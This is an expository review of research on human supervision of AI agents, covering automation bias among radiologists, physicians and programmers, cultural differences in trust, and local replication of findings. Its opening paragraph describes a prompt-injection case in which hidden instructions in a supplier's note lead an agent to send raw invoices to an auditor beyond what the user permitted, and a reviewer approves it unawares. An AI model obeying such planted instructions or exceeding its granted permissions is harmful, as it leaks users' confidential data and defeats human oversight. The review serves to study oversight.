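Even a well-timed check is of little use if the request does not show what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. Even a careful reader who sees only this request would almost certainly miss the problem.

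Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests using one of four displays. The simplest briefly described the next action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices.

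People approved more than half of the unsafe requests with the simplest display and about a quarter with the statement of consequences. Most of the improvement came from adding the exact details of the action, then the instructions and the history. People approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests with the statement than with the log, but that difference may not be real, and the statement had no advantage over the log when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fuller displays.

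Decisions took about twice as long with the statement as with the simplest display, so c rose along with d. The slower check is worth the extra time if p × L × the increase in d exceeds the increase in c. Even a small chance of a violation would justify the extra seconds for an agent that can send out confidential files, while the short description is probably enough for one that renames photographs.

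The approval rates themselves are unlikely to apply to ordinary work, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably approve a larger share of them because of the prevalence effect, whichever display they used.

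## Professional expertise and high-stakes fields

The people who judged those requests were volunteers, and much of the other evidence on supervising agents comes from students and paid testers. Professionals doing their own work know more about the task and have more to lose from a mistake. Employers can discount the worst laboratory results if this protects professionals from following bad advice, but if it doesn't, expert review of an agent's work is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

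### A survey of conflicting studies

Explainable AI systems give reasons for their recommendations. Some experiments with them find automation bias and others do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) argues that the results depend largely on who took part.

Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had participants with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Another three gave experts a task from their own job and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias had experts do realistic work.

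The survey's counts are unreliable. These groups contain ten studies with automation bias, but Ziadeh and Knoche give the total as nine and list one of the nine twice. Their introduction also cites one of the ten, a Mechanical Turk study, as finding little or no bias. Using the count of ten, bias appeared in all seven studies without realistic expert work and in three of the seven with it. If the four null results were distributed at random among the 14 studies, the chance of all four being in the realistic group would be about 3.5%. If the Mechanical Turk study was really a fifth null result, the chance of a pattern at least this strong would be about 13%.

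Even if the pattern is real, expertise may not explain it. Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have a reason to accept whatever the AI recommends. Four of the five studies that used them also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present. Knowledge, incentives and difficulty therefore varied together. A study with few experts may also be too small to detect any bias. Knowledge probably still plays some part, because participants in the greenhouse gas experiment accepted far more errors when they had to understand the reporting rules to spot them.

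One of the four null results comes from a study of public officials. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how staff who screened reports of child maltreatment made decisions when an algorithm's risk scores were sometimes wrong. The study is closer to ordinary work than any experiment with invented cases, but it covers only one kind of office, and the medical evidence is less encouraging.

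### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

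A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in an artery as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Both studies compared three levels of experience.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
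| **Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion** | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| **Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion** | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| **Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, without AI** | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| **Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, with AI** | 23% | 47% | 63% |

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but their advantage over the 11 inexperienced readers is too large to attribute to the small sample. Based on the spread among readers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct ratings in these cases is about 34% to 57% for the very experienced and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced.

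The published results compare right suggestions with wrong ones and give no figure for radiologists working alone, so it is harder to tell how much damage the wrong suggestions did. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to practice, since the AI was simulated. A product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

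In the aneurysm study, which has the missing comparison, all three groups dismissed the harmless variations about equally often without AI, so the very experienced readers do not seem to have found these scans easier. Experience may have helped them resist the false marks by making them more willing to keep their own opinion. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and each group probably had just three readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the result.

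In a University of Nottingham pilot study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the tool.

The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Of the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. So they flagged fewer cases of both kinds when they had the tool, which could happen if it made them more reluctant to flag anything. Eye-tracking gives some support to a different explanation, that they searched less carefully where the tool showed nothing. But they made only about 6% fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers, which seems too little to explain the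 whole drop in detection.

Agents pose both risks. A developer may follow an agent's wrong diagnosis, as inexperienced readers followed the false aneurysm marks, or overlook a problem because the agent did not mention it, as the Nottingham readers may have done. Experts resisted the false marks, but that is evidence only about the first risk.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI

Years in a profession are a rough measure of expertise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents who had completed a period of breast imaging training with earlier-stage residents. Wrong output from a language model nearly halved the earlier-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases. The advanced residents did about as well with wrong output as with right.

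This suggests that practice at the specific task can protect people long before they have 15 years' experience. But the advanced residents had also spent longer in radiology overall, so their breast training may not fully explain the difference. The early-stage residents also had trouble with the task itself. Even with correct AI output, they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases.

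Knowing about AI seems to offer less protection. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half had recommendations without errors.

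*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss would be about 28 points on each flawed case if the others were unaffected. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

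KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, describes the comparison group as unassisted, but that group received good advice. The 14-point gap is therefore between physicians given good advice and those given bad advice, and the harm of bad advice compared with working alone could be smaller. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so training may have prevented some errors, but many still occurred.

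Information about the particular answer may help more. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases, again with errors in ChatGPT's answers to three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so the signal probably did more to direct attention to the wrong answers, although the trial did not test the two separately. The signal would be less useful if the other models tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

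### When the advice comes with evidence

In the trials in Pakistan, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, while Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a language model's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they could change their answer once they had seen the one from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them.

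Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). This happened in 15 of the 23 decisions where the physician judged that at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to. A citation could be about the right disease or drug without containing anything that proved the answer.

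The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The citations therefore may not have caused the physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally and that the numbers are small.

Explanations don't reliably help doctors reject wrong advice either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with systematically biased AI predictions. When those predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Similarly, a coding agent's citation of documentation could fail to help a developer reject a wrong change if the developer checks that the page exists but not that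 it supports the change.

Experts can also be too resistant to AI advice. CORA was right in 171 decisions that the physicians had initially got wrong, but the physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

The physicians in the CORA study usually kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, whereas most of the radiologists who saw a wrong BI-RADS suggestion gave a wrong rating. One of many differences between the studies is that the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A developer who receives a finished fix is in the weaker position of seeing the agent's answer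 first. Writing down the likely cause of the double charges before reading the agent's explanation would take a minute or two and might help, although none of these medical studies tested this with code.

### Small percentages and large ones

Some studies of specialists report very low rates of automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the harm rate when it was wrong was 10%. That rate would be higher if we excluded cases that the pathologists would have got wrong by themselves.

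The same calculation also changes the result for the dermatology physicians. They gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), or in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where they had the right answer and received a wrong recommendation. The 2.3% figure is more useful to a hospital estimating how many patients a particular tool will harm. For comparing experts with students, 35% is the relevant figure because it better reflects how well experts catch errors.

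*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been on the right side of a 25% threshold crossed to the wrong side after seeing the AI's estimate. In 29 others, the AI's estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable to the 61% of silent defects that programmers accepted in the coding experiment.

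These are all experiments, and doctors may take more care with real patients. But *Black Box Warning* cites a study with real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Responsibility for the patient may still have prevented other errors.

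### Cyber defence on a submarine

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a supervisor who often can't take an extra minute to decide, though a doctor reading a scan usually can. This supervisor is a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons. In their concept, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes, with an AI explaining why it flagged each anomaly. A serious intrusion appears in the same list as outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed.

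Conklin and colleagues propose using the submarine's data to estimate how busy the technician is. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. When load was high, the system would handle more of the unimportant alerts itself. When the submarine had an outside connection, and so was more exposed to attack, the system would show the technician more alerts. It could also pass difficult cases to a team on shore if communications allowed.

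Schemes that send the riskiest cases to people usually ignore whether the reviewer has time to think. The proposal addresses this weakness, but Conklin and colleagues did not test it on people. They call the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis, and say their rules need calibration. The figure of 15 vessels is therefore a designer's guess, supported by less evidence than the 70% limit on workload.

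They also argue that the conditions that make the technician busiest cut the submarine off from help. Their own rules only partly support this. They rate deep running as low load, although the crew can't reach the shore team then, and travel at periscope depth as high load, although communications may be possible.

Their evidence that people ignore alerts comes from other workplaces. According to a 2023 report they cite from the security company Vectra AI, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are genuine, and a team that chose at random which alerts to handle would miss about 510 of them. Analysts have good reason to learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless, but they will then miss an attack that resembles one of those kinds.

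Conklin and colleagues recognise that hiding alerts also creates a risk, because a technician who sees only what the system selects may start to approve all of it. They propose keeping a record of every hidden alert and regularly requiring the technician to review a sample. Both measures seem sensible, but reviewing the sample would take up time that the system was meant to save.

### What to compare instead of the field

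An expert's field is a poor guide to how well they will supervise an AI. Radiologists and pathologists both interpret images, but their results vary widely. The working conditions below are typical, and individual workplaces will differ.

| | Breast screening | Diagnosis with a language model | Cyber watch on a submarine | Software with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Usually the reader's own pace, often under a minute a case | Minutes or longer | Depends on alerts and the tactical situation | The developer's own pace if the agent waits |
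| **Feedback on errors** | Slow; a missed cancer may take years to show | Uneven; some patients never return | Poor; a successful intrusion may stay hidden | Quick for failed tests, slow or absent for silent defects |
| **Accountability** | Personal and professional | Personal and professional | Military chain of command | Depends on the employer |
| **Training** | Long, in this particular task | Long, but across many conditions | Mainly in combat systems | Anything from none to decades |
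| **Authority to refuse** | High | High | Can dismiss an alert, but cannot fix every fault at sea | High, unless deadlines discourage it |

Training in the specific task is the best-supported predictor of performance. In the mammogram and aneurysm studies, more experienced readers did better when given wrong suggestions, as did the residents with training in breast imaging. In the coding experiment, better Python programmers resolved more silent defects. These results do not justify requiring a minimum number of years of experience, because each study grouped its participants differently and none tested for a cut-off.

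A senior developer reviewing an agent's change to the shop's payment code, which the developer wrote, is therefore in a similar position to the very experienced aneurysm readers. The same developer is closer to an early-stage resident when reviewing a mobile app in an unfamiliar language, even though the employer, job title and field are the same. Expertise may also fade, if the fall in unaided detection among the colonoscopy doctors reflects a real loss of skill.

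People probably need the authority to refuse, but it is clearly not enough, because they can use it only if they suspect that something is wrong. The physicians in Pakistan did not have to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still lowered their scores.

Evidence on time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but when they did, their estimates appeared to be further off under time pressure. There were too few such cases for a formal test. If this pattern is typical, a study that only counted errors would underestimate the effect of time pressure. The nuclear crews described earlier also worked while the process kept running, and it remains unclear how much their training protected them.

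Feedback should matter a great deal, because experts can't learn when to distrust a tool if they never find out when it was wrong. Programmers caught more silent defects after they saw their results, though practice may have helped too. The CORA study gave physicians no feedback, so it can't show whether feedback would have made them warier of the tool's citations.

Accountability is the hardest of the five to assess. RSNA reports Dratsch's view that people who feel responsible for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, and the survey's contrast between crowd workers and professionals is consistent with this. But professionals also know more, and none of the medical experiments here varied responsibility while holding knowledge constant. An employer therefore cannot assume that making developers answerable for an agent's code will help them catch more of its errors, especially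 in code they don't understand.

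## Differences between countries and cultures

Training and accountability vary from country to country, and people's willingness to rely on a machine may vary too. Suppose the online shop has developers in Pittsburgh, Taipei and Istanbul who all supervise the same agent. If national culture affects how people supervise machines, a finding from one office may not hold in the other two. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost all research on trust in automation has used Western participants, mainly Americans, so most findings would come from the Pittsburgh office.

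### Attitudes in the cockpit

Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997), in *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, surveyed 5,879 airline pilots from 12 nations. Among pilots who flew automated aircraft, agreement with 11 statements about automation differed between nations by an average of 53 percentage points. The differences were largest for statements about preference and enthusiasm for automation.

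Airlines have their own training and rules for using automation, so organisational culture could explain some of these differences, but the survey suggests that it explains less than nationality does. The range of agreement across nations was about four times the range across airlines in the same nation, which implies a gap of roughly 13 points between airlines. This comparison is biased towards nationality, because the highest and lowest of 12 groups will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of two or three. If a country contributed only two airlines, and airlines differed as much as countries do, the range across 12 countries would still be about three times the average gap between the two airlines. Nationality probably mattered more than the employer, but not necessarily four times as much.

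Another survey also suggests that employers make little difference. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward found that Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline gave very similar answers to those given by pilots at a different carrier a decade earlier. Pilots also felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it, so some of the gap between nations may come from how long their pilots had flown automated aircraft.

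These surveys measured pilots' attitudes to automation, which are a poor guide to how they used it. UT Austin's *UT professor studies influence of cultural factors in complex fields* (1999), a news item about Helmreich and Merritt's work, describes some cultures in Asia and Latin America as prone to "rely heavily on computerized equipment", the Irish as the least trusting, and Americans as in between. If that description is based on attitude surveys, it is too strong, because reliance is a behaviour.

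### Trust and checking in three countries

Chien and colleagues recruited 120 students at one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, and had them supervise five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, an automated aid marked a suspected target on a blurry picture and used colour to show how likely the target was to be real. Students could attack or decline immediately, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding. The aid was right 80% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the others.

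Chien and colleagues chose the countries to represent three types of culture. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, people supposedly trust strangers until they have a reason not to. In "honour" cultures such as Turkey, people are supposedly slower to trust and quicker to look for signs of betrayal. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, where standing depends on a stable hierarchy, people might treat the aid as an authority. They therefore predicted that the Americans would start with the most trust and monitor the aid least closely.

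| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in automation before the task (1 to 5)** | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| **Correct decisions about targets** | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| **Decisions for which students requested the sharper picture** | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| **Followed the aid to a wrong answer straight after its first failure** | 33% | 34% | 45% |

The prediction about initial trust was right, but the one about monitoring was wrong for Turkey. The Turkish students trusted the aid least and also checked it least. Overall, they agreed with its alarms about as often as the others did, but were more likely to agree with false ones. Someone who saw only the trust scores might have expected the Turkish students to be the most careful of the three groups.

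The differences in behaviour were also much smaller than the differences in the pilots' attitudes. Country accounted for about 6% of the variation in correct decisions and, judging by the published test statistics, about 2% of the variation in checking. A manager could therefore predict very little about how a student would supervise the aid from the student's country. In a related paper, *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions* (2016), the same research group found that individual differences significantly affected trust in all three countries.

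Even the small differences between countries could equally be differences between universities, because each country's participants came from a single university. The Turkish group also had more women than the other two (79%, against 67%), which could also contribute to the differences.

### When a gap in scores is not a gap in trust

People in different countries may use a rating scale differently. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people strongly trust an agent, 20% are neutral and 20% strongly distrust it. In the first country, these groups answer 5, 3 and 1, for an average of 3.8. In the second, people avoid the ends of the scale and answer 4, 3 and 2, for an average of 3.4. The gap of 0.4 is almost as large as the one between the American and Turkish students, although people in the two hypothetical countries trust the agent equally.

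A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, whichever country they come from. Without it, researchers can't safely compare average scores between countries. They can still compare the effect of improving the agent, as long as a given rise in trust changes answers by the same amount everywhere. The example fails this condition too, because moving from strong distrust to strong trust changes an answer by four points in the first country and two in the second. The same improvement in the agent would appear to raise trust half as much in the second country, so researchers could correctly find that it raises trust but misjudge by how much.

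In *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015) tested a trust questionnaire on Americans, Germans, Taiwanese and Turks and concluded that it was reliable across cultures. The 2018 study also found the same three components of trust in all three countries. The questions therefore probably measure the same attitude in each country, but the same score may still reflect different levels of trust in, for example, Turkey and the United States.

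On questions about the context in which people use automation, the American students averaged 3.46 and the Taiwanese students 2.86, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Avoiding extreme answers cannot fully explain this difference, because it pulls an average towards the midpoint but not past it. The Taiwanese students may really have been more sceptical, or a question may have meant something different in Chinese.

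The pilots' answers could have a similar problem if people in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Researchers can detect this by including statements both for and against automation. Counting how often people check a machine avoids the rating scale, which is a good reason to give the students' behaviour more weight than their trust scores.

### Cross-country evidence on AI

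In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and Sweden, respond to AI advice. About 1,000 adults in each country had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

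Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge makes them more balanced. But a changed answer may not be over-reliance, since much of the advice was right. The drop among people with the most background is also uncertain because there were few of them. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

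A much larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more countries but relied on self-reports. It questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Individual countries within these groups also differed. Only 30% of Australians, for example, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest figure for any country in the survey according to the University of Melbourne's *Media and Events*.

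This doesn't mean that people in emerging economies accept more faulty work from AI. Across the whole survey, two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, but that figure depends on what they remember and are willing to admit.

### What else differs between countries

Half of people in emerging economies reported some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies, and 80% used it regularly, compared with 58%. Trained people reported more trust, so the gap in trust between economies might reflect training instead of culture.

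A rough calculation suggests that training can explain only part of the gap in trust. The gaps in trust and in training are both 18 percentage points, so training could account for the whole gap in trust only if every trained person trusted AI and no untrained person did. If trust were 30 points higher among trained people than among untrained people, the difference in training would account for about five of the 18 points. Regular use, income and age might explain more, but they overlap, so their effects cannot be added together.

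Differences in profession and skill can also be mistaken for differences between countries. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, while the comparison group changed 23%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, which have a similar ratio.) Yet the two groups trusted AI almost equally, with averages of 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the comparison group on a scale from 0 to 1.

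Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education and training made them better judges of when to use AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to follow advice. The cadets also knew more about AI and took part in 2025, three years after the public did. Comparing the cadets only with the Americans in the public sample would at least have ruled out nationality as an explanation.

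With AI, organisational culture is harder to rule out as a cause of differences between countries than it was with pilots. Gillespie and colleagues found that in advanced economies, only about half of employees whose organisations used AI said their employer offered training in responsible AI. A developer whose manager expects every change by the end of the day may check an AI's work less than a colleague in another office, whatever country either comes from. A company could test this by comparing several teams within each country as well as comparing countries.

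An agent may also understand instructions less well in Turkish than in English, or explain its work less clearly. A developer in Istanbul who used it in Turkish and trusted it less would then be well calibrated, but researchers might attribute that developer's survey answers to a culture of distrust. To separate the effects of language and nationality, researchers could have bilingual developers supervise the same agent in both languages. None of the studies above varied the language of an AI model.

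### Average level or mechanism

Culture could change only how much of an agent's work people check on average, or it could change how they respond as the agent becomes more reliable. In the first case, developers in Istanbul might check ten percentage points less of the agent's work than developers in Pittsburgh, but both groups would check less as reliability improved. In the second case, greater reliability might lead one group to check less and the other to check more.

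Most of the evidence from the three-country experiment suggests a change in level. The more reliable aid received higher trust ratings in all three countries. Students also agreed with its alarms far more often, but this is weaker evidence, because someone who ignored the aids and judged every picture correctly would also agree more often with the more reliable one.

Checking may be an exception. With the more reliable aid, students checked a slightly smaller share of decisions in the United States (from 50% to 47%) and Turkey (from 43% to 41%), but a larger share in Taiwan (from 47% to 55%). This difference between countries was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but Chien and colleagues ran dozens of tests, and some would probably have been significant by chance.

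The effect of workload also differed by country. When the drones flew faster, the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 81% among the Americans but rose from 78% to 82% among the Taiwanese and from 74% to 78% among the Turks. Workload could have changed behavior in the same way in all three groups and still produced these results, because the groups differed in accuracy. Busy students generally followed the aid's alarms more, which helps people who are less accurate than the aid and harms those who are more accurate. This explanation is incomplete, because half of the students had an aid that was right only 60% of the time, and following that aid more should have harmed all three groups.

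The Turkish group had low trust in the aid but also checked it infrequently, so average trust did not predict average checking across the three groups. This doesn't establish a different mechanism, because within each country, the students who trusted the aid most may still have checked it least.

The nine-country experiment cannot answer the question, although it has far more participants. Horowitz and Kahn's model gave each country its own average rate of changing answers but estimated a single curve for the effect of AI background across all nine. The model would produce one curve even if the effect were steep in Japan and flat in Sweden. Estimating a separate curve for each country would be a better test, but the upper end of each curve would be very uncertain because there were only about 1,000 people per country.

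Culture therefore seems more likely to change how much people rely on a machine than how their reliance responds to its performance. Applying this to LLM agents is an extrapolation, because none of these cross-country studies had people supervise one. The students judged marked targets, and the public and the cadets received one recommendation at a time. Setting stricter review rules in Istanbul based on the Turkish students' results would be premature. If developers there did accept more faulty work, the shop should first check whether they had the same training, deadlines and kinds of task as the other offices, and whether the agent worked as well in their language.

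## Testing the findings again where they are used

An employer can test whether an older finding holds for its own developers by repeating the study with them. This local replication uses the agent, interface and tasks to which the employer plans to apply the result.

Repeating Mackworth's clock test exactly, with people watching a pointer that moves once a second, would show whether his 1948 finding that people detect fewer signals as time goes on was sound. A local replication would test whether the same decline occurs when the signals are dangerous commands among a developer's permission prompts.

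If the developers showed no decline, the old result might be wrong, or it might hold for clocks but not for prompts. Repeating the original experiment exactly helps to show which is true. In the student experiments on taking back control from automation, for example, the 2022 findings on trust and fatigue did not reappear in 2025 with the same simulator. If a company also failed to find them among its developers, it would have little reason to attribute that to the difference in setting.

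The study design also has to match the claim. Comparing detection in the first and third hours of a session can show whether it rises or falls, but testing a half-hour limit requires measuring detection every few minutes, which takes far more data.

### How the US nuclear regulator gathers evidence

Much of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on control rooms rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and on reports of operating experience, according to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues. Few experiments have taken place in nuclear settings.

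The regulator has drawn on controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and on SACADA, a database that records how licensed operators perform in training scenarios. It has also used studies of novices from the scientific literature, mostly on other kinds of work.

None of these sources of evidence is enough alone. The Halden experiments have the right people and controlled faults, but few crews can take part. Training records cover more operators, but instructors choose scenarios to teach skills, not to compare control-room designs. Researchers can recruit plenty of novices and control what they see, but novices don't know the plant.

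In 2012 the regulator began to set up its own test facility to fill the gaps. The researchers removed 43% of the controls from the simulated panels to make the work about as complex for novices as it is for operators. Crews are hard to compare because they can reach a good outcome by many routes, so a former operator on the research team played the crew's senior operator and kept each session on a similar course. After three experiments to develop the method, the team ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators. Their workload responses resembled the novices' but differed in some details.

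The facility's results show why local tests are useful. In one experiment, novices worked either with automation that waited for their approval or with automation that acted unless they objected. Automation that acted unless they objected sped up some responses, but it sometimes increased time pressure and workload, particularly on simpler tasks. Older research would predict a lower workload, because this is the higher degree of automation. A developer makes a similar switch when they stop approving each of an agent's commands and start interrupting the agent instead. In another experiment at the facility, detection fell from minute to minute during a five-minute task. Mackworth also found a decline, but half an hour would have been a poor estimate of when it begins in this task.

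Watkins and colleagues think novices can stand in for operators on tasks that follow a procedure and don't require a deep understanding of the reactor. They are more cautious about trust, and want further work on whether the novice results hold for experienced operators. By the same reasoning, paid testers may be adequate substitutes for developers in a study of permission prompts, but less adequate in a study of changes to payment code.

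### Reweighting an existing result

A company can sometimes predict its own catch rate from someone else's study. If the study reports results for each group of participants, the company can weight them by its own mix of staff:

P*(detect) = Σ P(detect | group) · P*(group)

Here P(detect | group) is the share of errors that a group caught in the study, and P*(group) is that group's share of the company's staff.

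In the coding experiment on silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own ability in Python. Beginners, who could read and write simple scripts, resolved 16.7% of the defects. Intermediate programmers resolved 39.1%. Advanced programmers, who could comfortably write complex programs, resolved 57.1%. For a team with 10% beginners, 30% intermediate programmers and 60% advanced ones, the prediction is:

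0.10 × 16.7% + 0.30 × 39.1% + 0.60 × 57.1% ≈ 48%

The original sample, which had a smaller share of advanced programmers, resolved about 39%.

This prediction is very uncertain, because the groups contained only 6, 23 and 7 people, and each person had two silent defects. The figure for advanced programmers, which affects the prediction most, is 8 defects out of 14. Even if we treat every defect as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted 48% runs from about 31% to 64%, so the team may do no better than the original sample.

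The formula also assumes that programmers on the team would do as well as those of the same skill level in the study, although the agent, the interface and the work may all be different. The work alone could matter more than the mix of staff, since participants caught 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A company could weight by task as well, but the study had only 71 defects, or about four for each combination of its three skill levels and six tasks. Weighting also can't make up for groups that the study didn't include. Its oldest participant was 35, so it provides little evidence about developers with 25 years of experience.

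Reweighting an earlier study's results can replace a new study if the earlier one was large enough and used the same agent, interface and kind of work, so that only the mix of people differs. For instance, if the online shop had good data from Pittsburgh, it could reweight them by seniority to predict results in Istanbul, where more developers might be junior, as long as both offices used the agent in the same language.

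### Planting known errors

Without such data, the shop has to run its own test by planting errors and counting how many its developers catch. It can't calculate a catch rate from real errors, because it doesn't know how many the developers missed.

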